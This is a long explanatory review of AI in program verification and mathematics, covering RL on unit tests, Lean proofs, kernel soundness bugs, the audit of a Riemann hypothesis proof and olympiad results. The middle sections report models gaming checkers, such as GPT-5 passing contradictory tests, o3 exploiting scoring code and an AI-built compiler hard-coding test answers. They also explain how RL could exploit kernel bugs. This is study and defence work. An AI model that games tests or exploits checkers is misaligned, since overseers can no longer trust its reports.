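Records of individual runs also suggest that much of the evolutionary search is wasted. Pelleriti and colleagues analysed 121 runs of 100 steps each. The most common edit was adjusting numerical constants, and about 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The best program was typically only four to six edits from the starting one.

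A strong coding agent can run the search on its own. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single agent that decides when to call the evaluator, what to change and when to go back to an earlier version. The paper compares this agent with an evolutionary system, AdaEvolve, and allows each up to 500 evaluator calls per problem. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, the agent matched or beat AdaEvolve on all ten circle-packing problems and beat it on all five problems about avoiding small triangles. However, ShinkaEvolve, another evolutionary system, did better than the agent at scheduling database transactions. The limit on evaluator calls also did not cover the agent's own experiments in Python, which made up most of its tool calls, so the agent may have used more computing than AdaEvolve.

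These comparisons may not hold at other budgets. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that on some tasks, the best search strategy depends on the number of model calls. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) combines the two approaches by maintaining islands of programs, each with an agent that runs experiments between evaluations. It does not establish how much of the evolutionary structure such an agent needs.

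General models have also solved problems that a scoring function could not have settled. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a solution to Erdős problem 183, which concerns colouring the lines between points so that no triangle has all three sides the same colour. The problem is to determine how fast the largest possible number of points grows with the number of colours. An evaluator can score a colouring with five or six colours, but determining the growth rate requires a proof that holds for any number of colours.

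The best current results for finite constructions still depend on an evaluator, but an agent that calls the evaluator as a tool often does at least as well as a fixed evolutionary loop.

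## Tests, proofs and the gap between passing and being correct

AlphaEvolve uses a scoring program to choose among candidates while the language model stays fixed. Developers of coding models use a similar checker to train the model itself. They collect programming problems that come with unit tests. The model writes several programs for each problem, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to write programs that pass the tests.

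In a common version of this method, a program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 if it fails any. Training then depends on the program's advantage:

advantage = the program's reward − the average reward of all attempts at that problem

Suppose two programs out of eight pass the tests. The average reward is 0.25, so those two have an advantage of 0.75 and the other six have −0.25. Training makes programs like the two that passed more likely and those like the other six less likely. If one of the two is wrong in a way that the tests miss, it gets the same advantage as the correct one.

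Developers can often reuse the tests that open-source projects already have, without writing a formal specification. But a test suite only samples a program's inputs, while a proof covers all of them.

### A wrong program that passes its tests

This Python function is supposed to return the largest number in a list that isn't empty:

```python
def largest(xs):
    best = 0
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
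            best = x
    return best
```

A function meant to return the largest number in a list passes three tests, returning 3 for [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5] and 9 for [2, 9, 4]. For [−3, −1], however, it returns 0, which isn't in the list, because the variable `best` starts at 0 and no negative number exceeds it.

A programmer who tries a list of negative numbers will find the mistake immediately, but random tests may take longer. If each test uses ten whole numbers chosen uniformly at random from −100 to 100, only about one list in a thousand is entirely negative. A suite of 100 such tests has about a 91% chance of missing the mistake.

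A specification could require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list and also to be in the list. The function violates the second condition on [−3, −1], so that condition can't be proved. But if the specification contained only the first condition, Lean would accept a proof that the function satisfies it, because `best` never decreases and so ends up at least as large as every number in the list.

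### How often wrong programs pass

The benchmark SWE-bench gives models real bug reports from open-source Python projects and uses the projects' tests to decide whether a model has fixed the bug. In 2025, You Wang, Michael Pradel and Zhongxin Liu compared fixes that had passed with the ones human developers had written. They generated new tests and found that 29.6% of the passing fixes behaved differently from the developers' fixes on some inputs. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, but they judged 28.6% of these differing fixes to be certainly incorrect. They also found that 7.8% of fixes had been counted as correct despite failing the developers' full test suite. Together, these problems inflated the reported solve rates by 6.2 percentage points.

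*UTBoost*, a 2025 paper by Yu, Zhu and colleagues, used a language model to write extra tests for the same benchmark. The new tests exposed 345 wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. Correcting these results affected about a quarter of the leaderboard entries for SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark that people had screened for quality.

Many of these may be ordinary mistakes. *ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 study by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, looked for checker gaming, in which a model satisfies the tests without doing the task. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions has to fail, so every pass counts as gaming. In one version based on SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. This doesn't mean it games 76% of ordinary tasks, where an honest solution can also pass.

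The evaluation organisation METR found gaming on tasks that did have honest solutions. In 2025, it reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR thought the rates probably differed because o3 could read the whole scoring program in the research tasks.

These models are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones. But in 2026 Pelleriti and colleagues rescored evolved programs on private tests and found that newer systems still overfit.

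A program can be useful even if it games a few of its tests. De Moura's *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel AI agents in two weeks, for under $20,000. The compiler can build Linux and several large databases, but de Moura points out that it contains hard-coded values that serve only to satisfy its test suite.

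### Making tests harder to game

Adding tests can greatly reduce the share of passing programs that are wrong. DeepMind's AlphaCode team measured this in 2022 by manually checking one passing program for each of 50 contest problems. With about 12 tests per problem, 62% of the programs were wrong. After the team generated more tests, bringing the average to about 200 per problem, the figure fell to 4%.

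Developers can also limit what the model can see and change. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced gaming to nearly zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks because they could no longer learn from failed tests. A compromise, letting models read the tests but not edit them, prevented only some kinds of gaming. Letting the model stop and report a problem cut the gaming rate on one set of impossible tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3.

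De Moura thinks that property-based testing, which checks a general rule on many generated inputs, would probably have caught the compiler's fixed values. He also argues that a sufficiently adversarial system can overfit to any fixed testing strategy but can't game a proof. A proof does guarantee that a program meets its specification as written, but a wrong program can still satisfy a specification that is too weak, as in the `largest` example.

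### Training and testing models on verified code

*AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark of classical algorithms, divides a verified program into code, specification and proof. The form of the proof depends on the checker. In Lean, the model has to supply the steps through tactics. Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust) use an automatic solver that can fill in many of the steps, and the model gives it hints such as loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a loop repeats. For a correct version of `largest`, a useful invariant is that `best` is in the list and at least as large as every number checked so far. When the loop ends, it has covered the whole list, so the invariant implies the specification.

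Because a proof checker rejects a model's mistakes, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream.

Benchmark results vary with the checker and the task. *P³* (2026) compares several benchmarks, including Vericoding, which has 12,504 specifications and asks for both code and proof. In 2025, its developers reported that general models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. The task sets differ between languages, so these figures give only a rough comparison of the checkers. DafnyBench is easier because it provides the program and the model only has to restore missing hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes a re-evaluation in which the best single model solved about 89% of DafnyBench tasks, and all the models together solved about 96%.

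*VeriContest* (2026) separates writing code from proving it correct. Its main set has 946 problems from the programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a specification in Verus that experts have reviewed. GPT-5.5 had the following results in May 2026:

| Task | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 92.18% |
| Prove that given code meets its specification | 13.95% |

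The second score is already out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes an October attempt to solve the whole benchmark.

The gap in May is still relevant to whether a checker has to be exact. Coding models had become very good at a task that developers usually use tests to train them on, but were much worse at one with a stricter checker. An inexact checker can therefore be good enough for training if most programs that pass it are correct. The models had also been trained on far more ordinary code than Verus proofs, which may explain much of the gap.

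### A verified compression program

By early 2026, a general-purpose model could verify a realistic program. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude convert zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into Lean. According to de Moura, Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed little human guidance. It first wrote a readable Lean version, lean-zip, and ran zlib's existing test suite on it. After the tests passed, Claude proved theorems about the code. The last step, writing a faster version and proving it equivalent to the readable one, was still in progress in February.

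In simplified form, the main theorem is:

```lean
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

Claude proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for any compression level and any data smaller than a gigabyte. The size limit comes from the proof, not the zlib format. The proof uses "fuel", a cap on how many steps a function may take, and the limit guarantees that the fuel is sufficient. De Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed the limit.

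The theorem alone doesn't show that lean-zip compresses well, because two functions that return their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip compressed, not damaged files or files from other programs. Other proofs cover parts of the compression method, and passing zlib's tests is separate evidence that lean-zip handles the real format.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and had Claude look for faults with standard security tools. These included fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watches for crashes. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the code nearly 106 million times. They found no memory errors in the verified code, but two bugs outside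 it.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads ZIP archives, about which no theorems had been proved. The code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file could make it try to allocate more memory than the computer had and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that allocates memory for compiled Lean programs. If a program tried to create an enormous array, the size calculation could overflow, and the runtime would reserve far too little memory. This bug affected every version of Lean at the time.

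Neither bug contradicts the theorem, as kirancodes.me also notes. The theorem is about functions as Lean's logic defines them, but running them also requires a compiler and runtime. Faults outside the theorem can still crash a user's program. An earlier study of CompCert, a verified C compiler, similarly found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

### Proofs about compiled libraries

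One way to avoid trusting the compiler is to prove theorems about the machine code it produces. Anthropic and the company Theorem did this for 123 open-source libraries (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, Anthropic, 2026). They started from existing fuzz tests, which feed arbitrary data to a library to see whether it crashes. A fuzzer can try only some of the possible inputs, since there are 2⁸⁰ (about 10²⁴) inputs of ten bytes alone.

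Anthropic turned each fuzz test into a statement that, for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in libexpat, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

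The effort of formal verification is usually compared with that for seL4, a small operating-system kernel that experts verified by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts that work at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Claude's proofs came to about 180 million lines, by OpenNET's account, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions.

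The saving in human time is probably very large, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. Most of the new proofs show only that a program won't crash, and a library could still return wrong answers without crashing. The newer project also proved one result closer to seL4's: the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard.

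In *Lean*, a talk from May, de Moura (2026) gives a narrower comparison. The computer scientist Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs. A borrow checker checks whether a program uses references to data safely. The work took 27 working days, roughly four or five times faster than the estimated five to six months without AI. Sergey still had to supply some of the new proof strategies.

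Proofs about machine code depend on a model of the machine. Anthropic's model covers single-threaded programs on a RISC-V processor, with a fixed memory budget and an approximation of Linux. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with a different standard C library, glibc. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows that glibc is much harder to verify. One glibc routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps on the x86 processor that Leip's team used, compared with 14 instructions and 4 jumps in the corresponding RISC-V routine.

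The team nevertheless proved in Lean how a complete x86 program with glibc behaves, about six weeks after starting. Their theorem assumes one specific processor and a system on which certain memory requests never fail. The theorem would still hold if the program crashed while glibc was starting up, before the program's own code runs.

Google DeepMind used the same approach for the messaging app Signal. In Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), AI agents wrote more than three million lines of Lean to verify the app's main cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small test program for one-to-one messages, not the whole Signal library.

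Because of limits like these, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Experts can also miss gaps. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the core components of its virtual machine, SP1 Hypercube, in Lean. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, later described the known limits of that work and further gaps that researchers had only recently discovered.

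### Who checks the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) distinguish two errors that a proof checker can't detect. The formal model may not match the real program, and the specification may not express what people want the program to do.

Both errors are common in formal models and specifications written by AI. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark in which frontier AI models wrote formal models of real systems. The syntax was nearly perfect, but the formal models matched the behaviour of the real code only about 46% of the time. For one system, Claude essentially reproduced a specification from a well-known paper. It passed every check but had little to do with the actual program. Another study found that AI-written specifications in Verus left out assumptions about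 the input, accepted wrong outputs and rejected correct ones. AI judges missed a quarter of these failures.

A simple program can sometimes serve as the specification for a complicated one. In a March talk, *Lean: Machine-Checked Mathematics and Verified Programming* (2026), de Moura described a three-line function he had written, which applies an operation to every item in a tree. He asked an AI for a version that would handle deep trees better and a proof that the two versions always give the same result. The AI produced about 70 lines of code and proof without supervision. Anyone who wants to know what the longer program computes can read the three-line one.

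Amazon does something similar with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove theorems about a Lean model roughly a tenth the size of the production Rust code. These proofs don't cover the Rust code, so Amazon also runs about 100 million random tests every night to compare the two. According to de Moura, a test takes 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust, so the comparison needs about 20 minutes of computing. Amazon doesn't release a new version until the model, the proofs and the tests are all up to date.

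## Auditing a proof that the checker has accepted

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude over months of work. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post the prose version, which had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Lean's users and developers certified that the proof was correct, although nobody could have read it in that time.

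They relied on an audit that Buzzard had set out on Xena eight days earlier. It consists of four questions, which Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises roughly as follows:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, without extra assumptions?
4. Could the proof rest on a bug in Lean's kernel?

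The first question is about misformalisation and needs a human reader. Software can do most of the work on the other three.

### Compiling the code

Code that compiles on its author's computer may fail on another, because Lean and Mathlib change often. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore asks authors to publish a complete project, which records the exact versions it needs. It also asks them to check that the build includes the file with the main proof. If no other file imports that file, the build can succeed without Lean checking the proof.

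Very large proofs also need powerful hardware to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox, an environment that stops a program from affecting the rest of the computer. This is sensible because tactics are programs that Lean runs when it compiles a proof. A malicious tactic could delete files or tamper with the tools the auditor plans to use next.

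### Checking the axioms and the statement

For a finished proof, `#print axioms` should list no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard in Lean's logic. The Lean Language Reference warns about `sorryAx`, axioms that the author added, and names that contain `_native`. A `_native` name means that the proof relies on the output of a compiled program, which the kernel accepts without checking. Independent checkers can't verify such a step because they have no access to Lean's compiler.

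The axiom list can be misleading if a program in the project has added a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker catches this by reading the compiled files and passing everything in them through the kernel again. But it assumes the files have a valid format, so a carefully forged file might still pass.

Neither tool can check whether the theorem means what it appears to mean. Lean lets users redefine its notation and even its basic operations, so a line that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem may state something else. In May 2025, Rute (2025) asked on Lean's discussion forum for a secure tool that would compare a proof with a trusted reference statement. He wanted people to treat any false acceptance by such a tool as seriously as a kernel bug.

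Comparator, which checks an untrusted solution file against a trusted challenge file, now does this job. According to the documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, it works in four steps:

1. It builds each file in a sandbox and exports the result as data.
2. It checks that the theorem's statement, including every definition it depends on, is the same in both exports.
3. It checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms.
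4. It runs the exported proof through Lean's kernel, and through other kernels if the user chooses.

The export contains no executable code, so a malicious tactic can't interfere with later steps unless it has escaped the sandbox. The user must also not have compiled the solution beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge file.

Comparator is less reliable when the challenge leaves a definition blank, as the formal statement of Erdős problem 125 does by asking for "true" or "false". The documentation gives an example like this:

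```lean
def answer : Prop := sorry

theorem challenge : RiemannHypothesis ↔ answer := sorry
```

In this challenge, the solver is supposed to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. But it can define `answer` as `RiemannHypothesis`, which reduces the theorem to the statement that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts the trivial proof, so a person or another program has to inspect what the solver puts in the blank.

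### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even if a proof passes all these checks, the kernel may be wrong. This happened in July 2026 with the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a disproof in Lean that he had produced with AI assistance. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a soundness bug, but it contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel written in Rust, accepted it.

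*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) gives the sequence of events. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, a statement that is false by definition, and reported the bug. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone could have used the bug to "prove" any statement, including the Collatz conjecture itself. Lean's developers had a fix ready one hour after the report and released a corrected version the same day, but the false disproof had been public for three days before anyone reported the bug.

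The kernel was missing a check on nested inductive types, data types such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. Lean code written in the ordinary way would not have triggered the problem, because another part of Lean makes the same check before the definition reaches the kernel.

Nanoda did not have this bug, but it accepted the disproof because the version used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Its developers had fixed that bug by the time Gopinathan reported Lean's, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

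Another checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because it contained a copy of this part of Lean's kernel, including the bug. Comparator would not have been enough either, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), because it relies on the kernels it runs.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate search

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that year. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), the developers had fixed another soundness bug six days before they fixed that one, and Patrick Hulin had found it with GPT-5.6 Sol. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used a model specialised in cybersecurity to find more mistakes in Lean's kernel. People also found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel with a model's help.

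A kernel can reject every honest mistake for years and still have soundness bugs. Mathematicians' mistakes are usually missing cases or wrong inequalities, and the kernel catches both. Triggering a soundness bug takes a very unusual input that hardly anyone would write by accident.

Lean's good record with human proofs is weak evidence of how reliable its kernel would be when a model is trained or searches against it. Reinforcement learning rewards any proof the kernel accepts, so if one of millions of attempts happens to trigger a bug, training makes similar attempts more likely. Since a proof of `False` can be used to prove any theorem, one such bug could give the model full marks on every problem.

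So far, this danger is mostly theoretical. Breitner wrote in *Riemann con leche* (December 2026) that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He works on Lean's checkers, so he would probably have heard of a prominent case, although a successful exploit might go unnoticed. Models game test suites without being asked, but finding a flaw in a kernel is usually much harder than writing a program that passes a few known tests. This difference in difficulty may shrink as models get better at finding bugs.

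### Does adding kernels solve the problem?

De Moura replies that several independently written kernels are unlikely to have the same fault. He points out that the Collatz disproof needed two distinct bugs in two programs, and concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works if both kernels are up to date. By October 2026, Lean came with four additional kernels and a command that runs them all (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

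Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed by independent checkers. Two days after the Collatz fix, he wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) that he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He compared using one to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first car breaks down that the spare doesn't work either.

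Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the further bugs Selsam had found in Lean's kernel. This is good evidence that a second kernel can help. But those bugs came from a search by people who wanted to fix them, so they don't show how often a second kernel would stop someone who had designed a proof to get past both kernels.

The benefit of checking a proof with several kernels depends on how independent the kernels are. If each of five kernels had an independent 10% chance (an illustrative figure) of containing a bug that an attacker could use, all five would be vulnerable only once in 100,000 cases. But lean4lean had copied code from Lean's kernel, so those two were not independent. Someone with a strong model can also search every kernel for bugs, which makes it more likely that all of them will fail at once.

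An attacker can use a different bug in each kernel instead of a shared one, provided that a single proof can exploit them all, as the Collatz disproof did with two. De Moura's argument is therefore stronger against accidental errors than against deliberate attacks. Still, each additional kernel makes an attack harder, as does each bug that the developers fix.

A better defence is to prove that a kernel is sound. Claude, under Breitner's close supervision, wrote a kernel called con-leche in Lean and proved that it can't accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the kernel. Con-leche is also fast, and De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

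The proof does not cover the compiler and runtime that con-leche depends on. A fault in either could still cause a wrong verdict, and fuzzing had already found a memory bug in Lean's runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two kernels share a design, but that matters less than it did for lean4lean because the proof covers the shared design, and the kernels use different compilers and runtimes.

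This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound. An undiscovered bug in the official kernel could have caused it to accept a wrong proof, but only if the proof depended on that bug, which an ordinary mistake is unlikely to do.

Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. In Isabelle, people construct recursive data types and functions outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in the construction can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel handles more of this directly, so there are more places for bugs. Lean's developers are now working on simpler kernels too.

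Size is another problem. One Lean repository already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running external kernels does not scale to projects that large.

### The audit of the Riemann hypothesis proof

For the Riemann hypothesis, the first of Buzzard's questions was unusually easy to answer. The statement was already in Mathlib, and takes only a few lines. An equivalent version is:

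```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 →
    (∀ n : ℕ, z ≠ -2 * (n + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
```

The formal statement concerns the complex numbers *z* at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero. The condition in brackets excludes the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are already known. The statement also excludes 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics, though Lean assigns it a value. The hypothesis is that every remaining zero has real part ½. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this formal statement more than a year before Alpöge's proof existed, so nobody could have chosen its wording to make the proof easier.

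The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran many of the remaining checks with Claude Code on the day of the release. The table gives the main results from *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026).

| Question | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code compile? | Build all 175,187 files | No errors |
| Does it prove the statement? | Compare its copy of Mathlib with the official one | Identical |
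| | List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
| | Compare the theorems with a trusted challenge file, using con-leche | All match |
| Could it rest on a kernel bug? | Run every file through Lean's kernel again | All accepted |
| | Run nanoda on the exported proof | Accepted in 28 minutes |
| | Run con-leche on the exported proof | Accepted in just over 3 minutes |
| | Run lean4lean on every file | All accepted |

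The comparison with the official Mathlib matters because an altered copy could have changed the meaning of `RiemannHypothesis`. The challenge file contained five theorems because Alpöge and Claude had also proved a more general version of the hypothesis, which covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

Some checks needed a second attempt. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computing steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. A newer version of con-leche accepted it. When Sutherland updated his page that evening, the full Comparator run and the official kernel's check of the exported proof were still in progress. The export is about 62 gigabytes, and the official kernel can use only one processor thread at a time.

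The next day's certification filled these gaps. The Lean and Mathlib communities reported that Comparator had also confirmed the statement, and that the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several kernels by other developers had accepted the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The kernels read only that file, so malicious code in the original source could not have affected them.

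On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that was more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Comparator checked it with two versions of Lean's own kernel and the four additional kernels, and that all six accepted it after five hours. His computing cluster did not allow the sandbox, but Sutherland's runs with it gave the same result. The short version is a rewriting of the original, so it isn't an independent proof. But if the original had depended on a kernel bug, the faulty step would have had to remain after the rewriting and be accepted by all six kernels, including the two whose algorithm has a soundness proof.

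## Formal and natural-language provers on competition and benchmark problems

Contests and benchmarks allow a direct comparison between formal provers, which write Lean, and natural-language provers, which write mathematical prose. AlphaProof, which depended on Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 together achieved the best AI result at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). A year later, Rute wrote on Lean's discussion forum that Lean had been the only way to do well at the IMO in 2024, and that this was starting to change.

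### Five problems each at the 2025 Olympiad

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both tested general language models that wrote their proofs in prose. Each model solved five of the six International Math Olympiad (IMO) problems, scoring 35 points out of 42. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, its model read the official problem statements and had the same nine hours as the human contestants, with no tools or internet access. DeepMind's model also worked from the official text within the contest's time limit. Willison reports that IMO coordinators certified DeepMind's result. OpenAI had former medallists grade its proofs.

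Two other companies published proofs in Lean. Harmonic's Aristotle proved five problems, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover proved four at first and a fifth later. Harmonic's *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad* stresses that nobody had to check its proofs by hand, because Lean had verified them. But according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, people first had to rewrite the questions in a form the models could use, and the models then took days.

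Translating a problem into Lean can also make it easier. The five non-geometry problems at the 2025 IMO all asked for an answer as well as a proof. If the translator writes the correct answer into the Lean statement, the formal prover only has to prove it, while a model working in prose also has to find it. Myers (2025), in *IMO 2025 problem statements*, published Lean versions of the problems and argued that companies reporting results in Lean should use a shared version, since their results would otherwise be hard to compare.

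The number of attempts is harder to control when proofs are written in prose. OpenAI and DeepMind each published one proof per problem, but a system can write many drafts first, and picking the best of 100 takes mathematical judgement. Myers wanted the AI to make that choice itself and the coordinators who had marked the human contestants to grade the result. With a formal prover, nobody has to choose, because Lean rejects every draft that contains an invalid proof.

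The tie is weak evidence that the two approaches were equally strong. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Systems of quite different ability could therefore have got the same score.

### Lean within exam time at the Putnam

In December 2025, Axiom Math received the Putnam competition problems from an official proctor as each half of the exam began. Its system, AxiomProver, solved all 12 in Lean, eight of them before the exam ended, according to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). The other four took a few more days. Zhao (2026), in *AxiomProver solves Putnam 2025*, adds that the company validated the proofs with SafeVerify, a program that AlphaProof Nexus also uses.

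AxiomProver can translate a problem from ordinary language into Lean without a human translator, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). General models working in a loop with Lean have since solved all 12 problems too.

### Full marks in prose at the 2026 Olympiad

Seven of the 666 human contestants at the 2026 IMO in Shanghai scored full marks. Within about a week, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), announced that their AI models had done the same. According to Xiaohongshu, as reported by AFP in The Standard, companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, had to submit within a time limit, and could not intervene while the model worked. The IMO's organisers then graded the solutions. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026)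 describes the result as a first for AI.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on the same problems outside the official process and describes the set-up in the model's *System Card* (2026). The model wrote prose proofs without tools, with a limit of 256,000 tokens per solution. One solution hit that limit, so Anthropic ran it again with less reasoning effort. The model's training data ended in May, two months before the contest, so it could not have learned the solutions in training.

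Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each problem. A model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and Anthropic checked the schemes against published solutions. Three AI models graded every proof separately, and a proof counted as correct only if all three agreed. All 24 proofs passed. Human experts then graded one solution per problem, which Anthropic had specified in advance, and gave each the full seven points.

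The total of 42 points is well supported because human experts read the complete set of solutions, not a selection chosen for quality. The grading panel is less well tested because it passed every solution, so the experts' agreement with it doesn't show whether it would have rejected a wrong one.

In an informal test, the technology investor Deedy Das gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported full marks for all four. Axiom, the only one of these companies that specialises in Lean, was the closest thing to a formal-prover entrant. The test wasn't officially graded, so it can't establish much about how formal provers compare with the others.

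After 2024, using a checker brought no visible advantage in the number of Olympiad problems solved. In 2025, the formal provers at best tied with the prose models, and took longer. A year later, Opus 5 solved every problem without a checker. These results don't show what role Lean or other checkers may have played in training the prose models. The formal provers still offered certification, because their proofs didn't need a jury to check them.

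### Separating mathematical skill from skill in Lean

A model can fail to produce a Lean proof because it doesn't understand the mathematics or because it can't write it in Lean. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two causes in *FATE*, a benchmark with three sets of algebra problems. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of PhD qualifying exams or beyond. Lean specialists wrote the formal statements, and two reviewers spent more than 20 hours each checking them.

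Each model had 64 attempts per problem and passed if Lean accepted any of them. The table shows six of the eight models.

| Model | Type | FATE-M | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised | 62.7% | 3% | 0% |
| o3 | General | 51.3% | 3% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | Specialised | 48.7% | 2% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | General | 45.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | Specialised | 36.0% | 2% | 0% |
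| DeepSeek-R1 | General | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |

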